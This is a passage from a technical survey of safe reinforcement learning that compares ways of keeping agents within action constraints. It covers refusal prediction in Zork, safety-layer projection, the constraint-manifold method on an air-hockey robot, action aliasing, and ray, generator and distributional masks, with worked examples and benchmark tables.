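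Reboul and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. In some runs, the agents knew an earlier mask and the maximum distance between it and the new one. When they lacked this knowledge, the algorithms performed about equally well, with a slight advantage for λ-planning as the number of features grew. The knowledge greatly reduced the reward lost by both algorithms, and λ-planning did better for every number of features except the smallest. λ-planning's advantage shrank when the new mask could be very different, because the agent then had few certified actions for planning a route that lost little reward. The small gains added up over a chain of five related tasks.

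These problems are tiny and fit the model perfectly, so they show that planning can help but not how well the method would work on a real building.

### Learning from refusals, with and without penalties

The simulations also leave out penalties, although Reboul and colleagues say that penalties have "terrible performance" as a way of learning a mask. When a refusal is signalled only by a penalty added to a noisy reward, the agent can need many more attempts to detect it. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty is 0.1, the agent needs about 100 attempts before the noise in its average reward is as small as the penalty, whereas one explicit refusal would have been enough. A penalty of 10 would stand out after one attempt, but large penalties seemed to discourage exploration in μRTS.

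Two earlier methods already kept refusals separate from the reward. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) studied Zork, a 1970s text adventure in which the player types commands and the game responds with messages such as "you cannot take that". They point out that an agent is slow to learn from reward alone that a command is useless. As in Craftax, a wasted step reduces the expected reward by only 1 percent when γ is 0.99. According to a theoretical bound they cite, the number of attempts needed to detect such a small difference grows with (1 − γ)^(−5), which is 10 billion for this value of γ.

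Their agent has a second network that learns to predict refusals. The agent removes a command only if the predicted chance of refusal, minus a margin for uncertainty, is above 0.6. For example, if the predicted chance is 0.9, the agent removes the command when the margin is 0.2, but when the margin is 0.4 it keeps the command until it has more evidence. The agent also leaves removed commands out of the maximum in the Q-learning target. This avoids the error in the Pong example, where the mask was only half applied.

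In a quest with 215 commands, this agent did about as well as one with a hand-picked list of 35, and much better than ordinary deep Q-learning. In the full game, with 1,227 commands, it scored 16 points, while an earlier agent with about 500 commands scored 8.8. With only the 131 commands needed to finish the game, it scored 39. The maximum is 350, so the agent left most of the game unsolved even with the useless commands removed. The scores are averages of the best result in each run, so they overstate typical play.

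*I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) leaves every action available. One network predicts which actions the environment will accept, and an extra term in the training loss pushes the value of a refused action at least 0.1 below that of every action predicted to be valid. A wrong prediction does less damage than it would if the action were forbidden, because the agent can still try the action and find out whether it works.

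One test used a maze where the colour of each room determined which 3 of 15 actions worked. Ordinary deep Q-learning reached the exit 20 percent of the time and often repeated actions that didn't work. The new method learned to avoid those actions and came close to the best policy. In a text game with 46 commands, ordinary Q-learning succeeded about half the time, and the new method again did better.

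The method assumes that the best policy never takes a refused action, since a refused action leaves the agent where it is. The Pong paddle without a "stay" action is a counterexample, because it can only wait at the top for the ball by pushing into the wall.

### How exact is the feedback?

Reboul and colleagues' method requires noise-free, numerical feedback that is a linear function of features the agent knows. The stability analysis for bricks meets the first two conditions because it always gives the same result for the same structure, and its scores show how close the structure is to breaking.

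Linearity is harder to satisfy. Suppose an agent assumes that the friction at the wall rises by the same amount with each brick in the row. It observes 0.04 newtons for one brick and 0.19 for two, so it predicts 0.64 for five. The true figure is 1.26, so the agent would certify the fifth brick as valid and the row would break. Adding the square of the number of bricks as a feature would fix this, but the designer would have to know in advance that it was needed.

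Zork and many machines return only a yes or a no. In the two-stud example, the agent would learn that (1, 1) holds and (1, 2) falls, but not by how much. It could still infer that (2, 1) holds, since (2, 1) has one more connected stud than (1, 1). But it would have to try (2, 3) to find out whether it holds.

Box packing fails the noise condition even in simulation. Shi and Majewicz Fey divide the bin into cells 1 centimetre wide, so the agent cannot detect small differences in position, and two stacks that look identical to it can end differently. When they ran the same placements in two physics simulators, both gave the same result for whether the stack held up only 67.0 percent of the time. Tuning one simulator to match the other raised this figure to 94.8 percent.

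If one answer in twenty is wrong, an agent that treats each as certain will soon permanently rule out good placements or accept bad ones. Zahavy and colleagues allow for noise by waiting until the evidence is strong enough, and they show that the number of wasted attempts then grows only logarithmically with time. For a stack of real boxes, it is probably safer to assume noisy feedback. Assuming exact feedback suits cases like the building simulation, where a deterministic program checks the placements, but the agent then learns what the program accepts, which may differ from what would stand up.

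## A ball on a track and an air-hockey robot: correcting continuous actions

A program can list every brick position or chess move, but it can't list every motor velocity because there are infinitely many. A designer could divide the range into steps, but a robot arm with seven joints and ten speeds per joint has 10 million combinations, and ten speeds are too few for precise movement. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that a designer can train a classifier in advance and use it to remove unsafe actions from a finite list, but that this is much harder with infinitely many actions.

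A constraint function that returns a number is more useful here than one that returns only yes or no. For a ball on a track that ends at position 1, it could return the ball's next position minus 1. A result of −0.2 means the action is valid with 0.2 to spare, and 0.03 means the ball would overshoot by 0.03. The program can use the overshoot to calculate the projection.

### The smallest correction

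Dalal and colleagues add a "safety layer" after the policy network. It first predicts how the proposed action a will change the constrained quantity c, which is the ball's position in this example:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here g(s) is the amount that each unit of action adds. A small neural network computes it from the state, after training on records of earlier states and actions. The prediction is a straight line in the action, which makes the next step easy. If C is the limit, the nearest action that respects it is

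a* = a − λ·g(s), where λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)·a − C) / (g(s)·g(s)))

Suppose the ball is at 0.95, the limit is 1, and each unit of action adds 0.1. The policy proposes 0.8, which would take the ball to 0.95 + 0.08 = 1.03. The overshoot is 0.03, so λ = 0.03/0.01 = 3 and the corrected action is 0.8 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to 1. If the policy had proposed 0.4, λ would be zero and the action would not change.

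When an action has several components, the layer changes each one in proportion to its effect on the limit. If only the first component moves a ball toward a wall, the layer leaves the second unchanged, so the ball can slide along the wall.

The formula assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time. Suppose a ball in a square is at (0.95, 0.95) and the policy proposes (0.8, 0.7). The layer corrects only the larger overshoot and returns (0.5, 0.7), which still takes the second coordinate past the limit, to 1.02. Dalal and colleagues had no problems with corners in their tests, probably because they started correcting well before the real limit. For more complicated limits, a general optimisation program can find the nearest valid action, but it takes longer.

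Correcting early also protects against errors in g. If each unit of action actually adds 0.12, the "safe" action of 0.5 takes the ball to 1.01. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the layer to keep the ball between 0.1 and 0.9, although the track runs from 0 to 1. With the limit at 0.9, the corrected action in the example is −0.5, which turns the ball around.

### Testing the safety layer

They tested the layer with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which the policy network outputs a single action and a second network, the critic, estimates the action's value Q. Training shifts the action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

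In two tasks, the agent set the velocity of a ball to follow a target along a track or inside a cube. In the other two, it steered a spaceship between walls by firing its engines. An episode ended as soon as the ball left its region or the ship touched a wall. For comparison, other agents were trained with a penalty for getting close to the boundary, using six different widths for the penalty zone. Many episodes still ended in a violation at every width, and the best width differed between tasks with no clear pattern.

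Agents with the safety layer violated no constraints in any of the ten runs of each task, and they learned faster. In the spaceship tasks, only these agents learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and restarting before they could find the only reward.

The count of zero excludes violations during data collection. To train g, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending if the agent broke a limit. For a real machine, they suggest setting a cautious limit during this phase and having a backup controller take over when the machine reaches it. Unexpectedly, when each episode repeated one random action, the network predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked less well, so low prediction error doesn't guarantee a good safety layer.

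The spaceship is also a harder case in principle, because its engines affect its position only by changing its velocity. A correction one step before the wall may come too late. A margin of 0.05 was enough in a corridor of width 1, but a faster ship would need a wider margin or a limit that accounts for more steps ahead.

*Train Reinforcement Learning Agent with Constraint Enforcement*, from the software company MathWorks, uses a version of the ball task. The agent chooses a velocity between −1 and 1 every tenth of a second, so one unit of action adds about 0.1 to the position, as in the worked example. With the correction, the agent learned to follow the target within 40 episodes, and no episode ended early. Without it, learning took about 90 episodes and the trained agent stayed further from the target. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference in speed could be partly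 luck.

MathWorks describes the constraint network's typical error of 0.091 as small. If this is an error in position, it is nearly as large as the furthest the ball can move in one step, and only slightly smaller than the 0.1 margin at each end of the track.

### A mallet that has to stay on the table

In air hockey, players use mallets to hit a puck across a smooth table. A robot arm that plays the game has to keep its mallet inside the edges of the table and its joints within their range. It also has to keep the mallet at exactly the height of the table. This requirement is an equation rather than a limit, so a random movement of the arm will almost never satisfy it. *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) loosened the requirement to 2 centimetres either side of the correct height for three comparison methods, to make exploration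 easier.

*Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that handles equations and limits together. The method first turns every limit into an equation by adding a slack variable, which measures how far the state is from the limit. For the ball, "x is at most 1" becomes x + μ = 1, where the slack μ cannot be negative. At position 0.95, μ is 0.05. The states that satisfy all the equations form a smooth surface, the constraint manifold. The agent can only choose among directions that run along this surface, known as tangent directions. The method is therefore called ATACOM, for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold".

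The simplest test is a point that has to stay on a circle of radius 1. At (1, 0), the point can move only straight up or down, so the agent chooses one number, its vertical acceleration, instead of two. For a robot, the program collects the derivatives of all the constraint equations in a matrix J and finds the directions N for which J·N = 0. Moving in these directions keeps every equation satisfied, and the agent decides how far to go in each. Each equation makes the learning problem smaller by removing a direction that the agent would otherwise have to explore.

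Real controllers move in short straight steps, so they drift off a curved surface. A step of 0.1 straight up from (1, 0) ends at (1, 0.1), which is 1.005 from the centre. At each step, the program adds a correction that pulls the point back towards the circle.

A motor also can't stop instantly, so the method limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary, in proportion to the distance left. For example, with a proportionality setting of 0.5, a mallet 0.1 metres from the edge may approach it at no more than 0.2 metres per second.

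### Slowing down before the limit

In a later version, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, made the slack harder to use up as it shrinks. They multiply its rate of change by a function α(μ) that falls to zero at the limit. For a ball whose velocity the agent controls directly, the share of the chosen velocity that remains is

α / √(1 + α²), with α = exp(β·μ) − 1

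The setting β controls how close to the limit the damping begins. The table compares the safety layer with this method for a ball that the agent tries to move towards the limit at 0.8. In this comparison, β = 10 and the safety layer has no extra margin.

| Position of the ball | Velocity after the safety layer | Velocity on the constraint manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
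| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The safety layer acts only when the next step would break the limit, while the constraint-manifold method slows the ball gradually. A larger β lets the ball move freely for longer, but the robot must then update its velocity more often because the permitted directions change abruptly near the limit.

The method needs smooth constraint functions, a fairly accurate model of how the robot moves, and at least as many independent controls as limits the robot reaches at once. These requirements are easier to meet for an arm on a fixed table than for a robot in a crowd. In a test with ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns at up to one and a half times the robot's maximum speed, the robot reached its target without a collision 87 percent of the time when given their exact velocities. When it treated them as stationary, the success rate fell to 24 percent.

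### From a simulated arm to a real one

The 2021 experiments were all in simulation, with a perfect model of the robot. On a flat arm with three joints, the constraint-manifold method collected more reward and broke the limits less than the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. The safety layer failed to learn the limits on joint velocity and was too restrictive elsewhere. The comparison favours the new method because it received the exact constraints, while the safety layer had to learn them from data.

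Liu, Tateo and colleagues also simulated an industrial arm with seven joints. The agent learned to hit the puck when the program recalculated the corrections at least every 4 milliseconds. When it recalculated them only every 20 milliseconds, the corrections grew so large that they dominated the agent's own actions, and the agent learned poorly.

The 2024 study moved to a real arm. Three million training steps would have taken more than 100 hours on the robot, so Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues first trained the agent in simulation. It scored in 87 percent of attempts in simulation but only 12 percent on the real table, where the arm and the puck moved slightly differently, which spoiled its aim. The agent then continued learning on the real robot for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. It played worse after 500 episodes than at the start, but by the end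 it scored in 71 percent of attempts. A conventional planning program scored in only 30 percent, although it hit the puck harder, at 1.23 metres per second compared with the agent's 0.97.

The largest constraint violation in these tests stayed close to zero, which made the result possible, since an agent that crashed its mallet into the table while experimenting would not have lasted 3,000 episodes. The 71 percent comes from 100 attempts after a single training run, so another run might end higher or lower. The improvement is still too large to be due to chance.

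An inaccurate model weakens the protection. In simulation, about 0.1 percent of training episodes broke a limit when the program knew the arm's true maximum speed. Violations generally became more common when it assumed a higher speed than the arm could reach. The arm then couldn't carry out some commands, including ones meant to keep it safe. Assuming too low a speed was safer but made the robot's shots weaker.

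### Later versions of the method

When the agent also has to learn the constraint, each improvement to the constraint changes the movement that a given choice produces, so old value estimates become wrong. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by estimating the value of the command that finally reaches the robot, because that command's meaning stays the same when the constraint changes.

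Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, placed the constraint-manifold layer after robot foundation models, which are large networks that learn many tasks from human demonstrations and take instructions in words. The layer needed no extra training. In simulated air hockey, a model called OCTO broke the limits throughout its training without the layer but stayed within them with it, and its scoring improved either way. On a real arm that picked up fruit and balls, the layer prevented collisions, though successful attempts took 25 seconds on average instead of 23. It also raised the success rate in the easiest task, because the arm no longer lost its grip position by bumping into the table. The safety depended partly on human work, since Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes around the obstacles by hand.

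The original method damps movement away from a limit as much as movement towards it. In the ball example, an agent at 0.99 that chooses −0.8 gets only −0.08 at first, and it needs four steps to get back past 0.9 instead of two. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that calculates whether the chosen action would bring the robot closer to each limit and ignores the limits that it would move away from. With a perfect model this is as safe as before, because the only movements it no longer damps were safe anyway. In simulated robot tasks, agents using the new version learned considerably faster and sometimes ended up with better policies.

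### When different actions have the same effect

Correcting an action can also hide information from the learner. With the ball at 0.95 and the limit at 1, the safety layer changes proposed actions of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 all to 0.5, so they lead to the same next position and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

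Suppose the target is at 0.97, so the best action is 0.2, and the policy currently proposes 0.8. An algorithm such as DDPG checks whether a slightly smaller action would be better. But 0.8 and 0.79 both become 0.5, so the change makes no difference and the policy stays at 0.8. The ball keeps running to the end of the track, even though a much smaller action would be better.

How badly this affects learning depends on where the program applies the correction. If the correction is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of the proposed action, and a perfect critic would be flat above 0.5. A real critic has errors, which may by chance give it a slope in the right direction. If the correction is the last layer of the policy, the program multiplies the critic's gradient by the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposed one. This derivative is 1 below 0.5 and 0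 above it, so above 0.5 no gradient reaches the rest of the policy, however accurate the critic is.

When an action has several components, the learning signal disappears only in the direction of the correction. A learner that pushes a ball diagonally against a wall can still learn how fast to slide it along the wall, but in a corner it may lose the signal in both directions. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses this loss of signal through the rank of the matrix of derivatives, which is the number of independent directions in which the learner still gets a signal.

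Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable value. With A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm that draws actions at random and whose critic rates only states, they prove that the updates are identical too. The arrangements do differ with TD3, an improved version of DDPG. In their tests, both did about equally well at balancing a pendulum, but putting the correction in the environment was clearly better for flying a quadrotor, steering past obstacles and managing a building's energy. On those three tasks, some runs with the correction in the policy never learned the task.

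### Restoring the signal

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as its square. In the ball example, proposing 0.8 would incur a penalty of 0.09 and proposing 1.0 a penalty of 0.25, so the two proposals would receive different rewards. Unlike the penalties in μRTS, this one only has to train the policy to stop proposing invalid actions, because the projection already prevents them. The penalty can still distort the goal, and a large one made the pendulum agent much worse when the correction was part of the environment.

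A penalty in the reward doesn't help if the correction is inside the policy, because the derivative through the correction is still zero. One alternative adds the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls a proposed 0.8 towards 0.5, but the pull fades as the proposal nears 0.5, so the policy may stop at that boundary and never find the better action at 0.2. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the total of all future penalties for the proposed action. This critic bypasses the correction, and in their illustration it brings the policy to the best action inside the safe range.

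Both remedies helped TD3 in all four tasks. The second critic did better in three of them, and the simpler loss did better in the obstacle task, where the best path runs along the boundary anyway. In every task, the better of the two did at least as well as a penalty in the environment. However, these results use the best of four penalty weights for each method, and putting the correction in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Starting with the correction in the environment and a moderate penalty is probably sensible for most projects.

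Another approach avoids sending many actions to the same point. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a normalizing flow, a network that can be run backwards, so two different inputs never give the same output. The policy chooses an input, and the flow turns it into an action. The training loss penalizes actions that break a limit and favors spread-out outputs, so that the flow covers the valid actions instead of collapsing onto a few. This training requires only a measure of how far an action breaks the limits, whereas an earlier version required a large sample of valid actions, which can be hard to produce.

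On several benchmarks, the flow-based method broke the limits less than a tenth as often as the best earlier methods and earned similar or better rewards. But the flow is approximate, so Brahmanage and colleagues still project its output when it falls outside the limits. Aliasing can therefore still occur, but only for those actions.

The constraint-manifold method also keeps actions distinct, which gives a clear signal. With the settings from the table, proposed velocities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 at position 0.95 become 0.33, 0.44 and 0.54. Holding a velocity of 0.54 for a tenth of a second would take the ball to 1.004, so the method needs frequent updates to stay safe.

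Both approaches continue in papers from 2026. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* projects actions onto a safe set that changes with the state and trains the policy through the projection. Even when a projection is differentiable, its derivative can be zero. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to map the policy's numbers to valid ones when the agent adds a piece to a graph. The mapping depends on the part of the graph where the piece will go and the rule the agent has chosen for adding it.

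### Bounds that change with the state

For the ball, there is a much simpler solution. At position 0.95, the valid velocities run from −1 to 0.5, so the program can stretch the policy's output z, between −1 and 1, to fit this range:

a = −0.25 + 0.75·z

Outputs of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 now give actions of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. Every valid action remains available, no two outputs give the same action, and the derivative is always 0.75. Random exploration also improves. If the agent samples velocities uniformly between −1 and 1, projection turns a quarter of them into exactly 0.5, whereas rescaling spreads them evenly over the valid range.

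The drawback is that the same output no longer always produces the same action. In the middle of the track, z = 0 keeps the ball still, but at position 0.95 it moves the ball back at a speed of 0.25. The policy has to learn this shift, which may be difficult if the bounds change abruptly.

A program can also clip an action to the bounds instead of rescaling it. Liu, Tateo and colleagues do this for the acceleration of each joint. Their upper bound is K·(v_max − v), limited to what the motor can deliver, where v is the joint's velocity, v_max is its maximum velocity and K is a constant. With K = 10, a maximum velocity of 1 and a motor limit of 5, a resting joint may accelerate at up to 5, a joint at 0.8 may accelerate at up to 2, and a joint at 1.1 has to brake at 1 or more. Clipping is simple and prevents overshooting, but with a single action it is the same as projection and has the same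 flat region.

Separate bounds work well when each action has its own limit, but poorly when a limit involves several actions together, as with a mallet whose position depends on every joint. Suppose the squares of all the joint velocities may add up to at most 1. The largest separate bounds that never break this rule cover 64 percent of the valid actions for two joints, but only 3 percent for seven. Separate bounds always form a box, and masks for continuous actions reduce this loss by using other shapes.

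## Reach-avoid and quadrotor tasks: masks for continuous actions

In one task, a small drone with two rotors flies in a vertical plane. The rotors' combined thrust lifts the drone, and the difference between their thrusts tilts it. The safe thrust for one rotor therefore depends on the thrust of the other, so a separate limit for each rotor excludes many safe combinations. Stolz and colleagues developed three masks for sets of valid actions that such separate limits can't describe, and tested them on this task and three others.

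### Building a shape from arrows

The masks need the set of valid actions in the current state, which Stolz and colleagues call the relevant action set. This set has to be convex, meaning a straight line between any two valid actions contains only valid actions. The program must also be able to compute the set's centre and the points on its boundary. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but can't drive straight on, its valid steering angles form two separate ranges, and the mask would have to exclude one of them.

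In the experiments, the valid sets are zonotopes. A zonotope is defined by a centre c and a few vectors called generators. It contains every point you can reach from c by moving along each generator, forwards or backwards, by up to its full length. Formally, it is the set of points c + G·β, where the columns of G are the generators and each entry of β lies between −1 and 1.

A zonotope built from two arrows in a plane is a parallelogram, and one built from three is a hexagon. For the drone, the arrows were "both rotors up", "one up and the other down" and "first rotor up". A zonotope is symmetrical about its centre, so if a limit cuts off one side of the action space, the zonotope may have to shrink on the other side too.

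### Scaling, mapping and cutting off

The ray mask scales every action towards the centre of the valid set:

a′ = c + (d_valid / d_all) · (a − c)

Here a is the proposed action, d_valid is the distance from the centre to the edge of the valid set in the direction of a, and d_all is the distance to the edge of the whole action space in the same direction.

Suppose actions run from −1 to 1 and the valid set runs from −1 to 0.2. The valid set's centre is −0.4. The valid set extends 0.6 to the right of this centre and the action space extends 1.4, so the mask multiplies distances on that side by 0.6/1.4. A proposed action of 0.8, which is 1.2 from the centre, becomes −0.4 + (0.6/1.4) × 1.2 ≈ 0.114. Both extend 0.6 to the left of the centre, so actions there don't change.

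With the generator mask, the agent chooses a point z in a hidden cube, with one coordinate between −1 and 1 for each arrow, and the program computes a′ = c + G·z. In one dimension this is a′ = −0.4 + 0.6·z, the same stretching of the policy's output that worked for the ball on a track.

| Output of the policy | Projection | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.08 |
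| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.029 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.186 | −0.34 |
| −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.82 |

Projection maps 0.8 and 0.6 to the same action, which causes the loss of learning signal described for the ball. Both masks map them to different actions, but they also change 0.1, which was already valid. The agent can still reach every valid action. For example, it can get 0.1 from the ray mask by proposing 0.767.

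The table shows that the ray and generator masks are not equivalent when the valid set is an off-centre interval, although Stolz and colleagues write that they are equivalent for intervals.

Of the masks for continuous actions, the distributional mask is most similar to the masked softmax for discrete actions. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the valid set and scales up the density inside, without moving any action. For example, if the valid set runs from −1 to 0.2 and the policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, 63 percent of the probability lies in the valid set, so the mask divides the density there by 0.63.

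Sampling from the remaining actions is difficult because there is no simple formula when an action has several components. The program instead takes a random walk inside the valid set. At each step it picks a random direction and draws a new point along it from the policy's density, cut off at the edges of the set. The walk takes N³ steps for N components, which means 8 steps for two rotors and 216 for six motors.

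### What happens to the policy gradient

The ray mask leaves the policy gradient unchanged. Each executed action comes from exactly one proposed action, and the scaling doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so

∇ log π′(a′ | s) = ∇ log π(a | s)

PPO can therefore keep its usual update, using the proposed action. For the same reason, PPO works the same way whether the ray mask is part of the policy or the environment.

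The generator mask has the same property if G is square and invertible, which requires as many arrows as action components. With more arrows, different inputs can give the same action. For example, with two arrows of length 0.4 and 0.2 in one dimension, the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) both move the action by 0.2. The update then has to use the probability of the action instead of the input. If the policy is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, the gradient with respect to the mean is

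Gᵀ (G Σ Gᵀ)⁻¹ (a′ − c − G·μ)

This formula treats the normal distribution as unbounded, although the hidden cube is bounded. But unlike with projection, there is no flat region, because the learner can still shift the action in any direction by changing the input.

For the distributional mask, the correct gradient has two terms:

∇ log π′(a | s) = ∇ log π(a | s) − ∇ log Z

Z is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to the valid set. Stolz and colleagues could not compute the second term for zonotopes, so they left it out. Their update therefore ignores the mask, although the agent still uses it to choose actions, as in the naive masking of the μRTS experiments.

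In the example with the normal policy, the actions left after masking average −0.25, although the policy's mean is 0. If every valid action has the same positive advantage, the simplified update pulls the mean towards −0.25 even though none of them is better than another. The missing term would have cancelled this pull. Stolz and colleagues suspect that this bias is why the distributional mask learned slightly less well.

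### Four tasks and their valid sets

In the Seeker task, an agent moves around a square and must reach a goal behind a circular obstacle. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision. On every other step, it loses 1 point plus its distance to the goal. At each step, the program searches for the largest zonotope of movements that keeps the agent inside the square and on the near side of a straight line touching the obstacle. The line makes the problem convex but forbids some safe movements past the side of the circle.

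Two tasks involve keeping a quadrotor drone hovering, one in a plane with two actions and one in three dimensions with four. A drone in a safe state may already be tilting too fast to recover, so Stolz and colleagues first computed a set of states that some action can always keep the drone inside, whatever the disturbance. The program then finds the largest zonotope of actions after which the drone is certain to stay in that set. In the plane, this search often found no solution when they restricted it to boxes. In three dimensions, the arrows they chose always gave a box, so that task doesn't test other shapes.

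The last task, Walker2D, is a simulated pair of legs with six motors. The squares of the six action values may add up to at most 1, as if the battery had a maximum output, and the episode ends if the agent exceeds this limit. Actions over the limit are illegal, whereas the other tasks exclude actions because they are unsafe. The valid actions form a fixed ball, which Stolz and colleagues approximated from inside with a zonotope of 36 arrows.

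They compared the masks with plain PPO and with a method that replaces each invalid action with a random valid one. They tuned each method's settings separately, then trained ten agents per method on each task. The table gives the average return in tests after training. The quadrotor scores appear to range from −1 to 0, where 0 is best.

| | Seeker | Flat quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
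| Valid share of the action space | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Plain PPO | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Not tested |

All the masks beat plain PPO, but they clearly beat replacement only in Seeker and Walker2D. On the two quadrotors, the four constrained methods are too close to rank. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks outperform replacement when the valid set is not too small. Walker2D doesn't fit this pattern, since it has the smallest valid set and masks show their largest advantage there.

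Plain PPO scored almost nothing in Walker2D because more than 92 percent of all possible actions end the episode. When Stolz and colleagues removed the power limit, plain PPO scored 2,178, about 12 percent more than the ray mask scored with the limit, but only 0.05 percent of its actions would have been valid under the limit. The ray mask's lead over the generator mask in Walker2D may depend on the number of arrows, because the generator mask did better in early trials with 12 arrows instead of 36.

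Most of the extra computing time goes into finding the valid set. A Seeker run took under 3 minutes with plain PPO, 42 with the generator mask, 52 with the ray mask and 97 with the distributional mask. Replacement took 49 minutes, so it has no clear speed advantage over masking when it needs the whole valid set. In Walker2D, where the set is fixed, the generator mask took 33 minutes and plain PPO 21. The distributional mask would have needed about 60 hours because of its random walks, so Stolz and colleagues left it out.

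### Replacement, projection and masking on one drone

An earlier benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues ranked replacement above projection and masking. It tested the three methods on a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each combination. All three methods used the same set of safe states, and the agents using them never left it. On the quadrotor, continuous-action agents trained without these methods still had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent after training.

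On the pendulum, most combinations ended with nearly the same score. The table gives the quadrotor scores in tests after training, where 0 is again the best score. DQN (deep Q-learning) and the discrete version of PPO both choose from a list of actions.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
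| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Replacement had the best average, −0.19 against −0.25 for each of the others, but the ranking varied by algorithm. Replacement also beat projection with SAC, another algorithm for continuous actions, scoring −0.15 against −0.20.

Projection puts the drone on the edge of the safe set, where few actions are valid at the next step, so a run of invalid proposals quickly leaves it with almost no valid actions. Small rounding errors could also leave the optimisation program without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable controller already exists.

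Their continuous mask was crude because it stretched the policy's output to fit a box that had to share its centre with the whole action space. In the one-dimensional example, that box covers only −0.2 to 0.2, a third of the valid set. Stolz and colleagues removed this restriction, and replacement no longer scored higher than the mask on the flat quadrotor, although their drone takes its commands in a different form and the scores aren't directly comparable. With discrete actions, the mask was exact and still scored lower than replacement, so the box can't explain those results. The discrete scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 for the mask in both cases, so the gap may be partly chance.

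The benchmark also compared learning from the action the learner proposed with learning from the corrected action the system carried out. PPO assumes that its data come from its own policy. On the pendulum with projection, it scored −0.06 when it learned from the proposed action and −1.14 when it learned from the corrected one. TD3 can learn from actions it didn't choose, and on the quadrotor with replacement, it made almost no difference which action TD3 learned from.

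Adding a penalty for each intervention raised the score of continuous PPO with replacement from −0.39 to −0.28 but slightly lowered TD3's. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty by default and replacing forbidden actions with a prepared fallback action as a simple first method.

### A later comparison with no clear winner

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares the ray mask with projection on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system with a battery and a heat pump. Besides PPO and SAC, it uses SHAC, an algorithm that calculates the gradient through the simulator instead of estimating it from samples. Higher returns are better:

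| Task | Algorithm | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO | −10 | −12 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −402 | −379 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −333 | −251 |
| Energy system | PPO | −2,293 | −339,006 |
| Energy system | SAC | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| Energy system | SHAC | −89,167 | −8,793 |

The quadrotor differences are within the margin of error. The differences in the energy system are huge, but their direction depends on the algorithm, so the choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the choice of correction. The paper attributes PPO's failure there to the ray mask shrinking the learning signal. In the one-dimensional example, a change of 0.1 in the proposed action changes the executed one by only 0.043. The settings may also have contributed, because the researchers tuned them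 for training without correction and then reused them. The figure for PPO with projection leaves out three of the ten runs, which never converged.

The same paper introduces a hyperbolic ray mask, meant to disturb valid actions less. It replaces the ray mask's constant scaling with a curve that is steep near the centre and flat near the edge. In the one-dimensional example, it maps 0.8 to 0.189 and 0.1 to 0.017, closer to projection but still distinct. With SHAC, the hyperbolic mask on its own gave worse policies than projection on the balancing tasks. With an added loss term for the size of the correction, it performed best of all on the quadrotor.

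The ray mask worked less well when it was applied only to invalid actions, scoring −432 on the quadrotor task instead of −251. The reason may be that this variant makes actions jump, as in the one-dimensional example. A proposal of 0.19 stays at 0.19, but 0.21 becomes −0.14, so a tiny change in the policy can reverse the movement. Applying the mask to valid actions as well avoids this jump.

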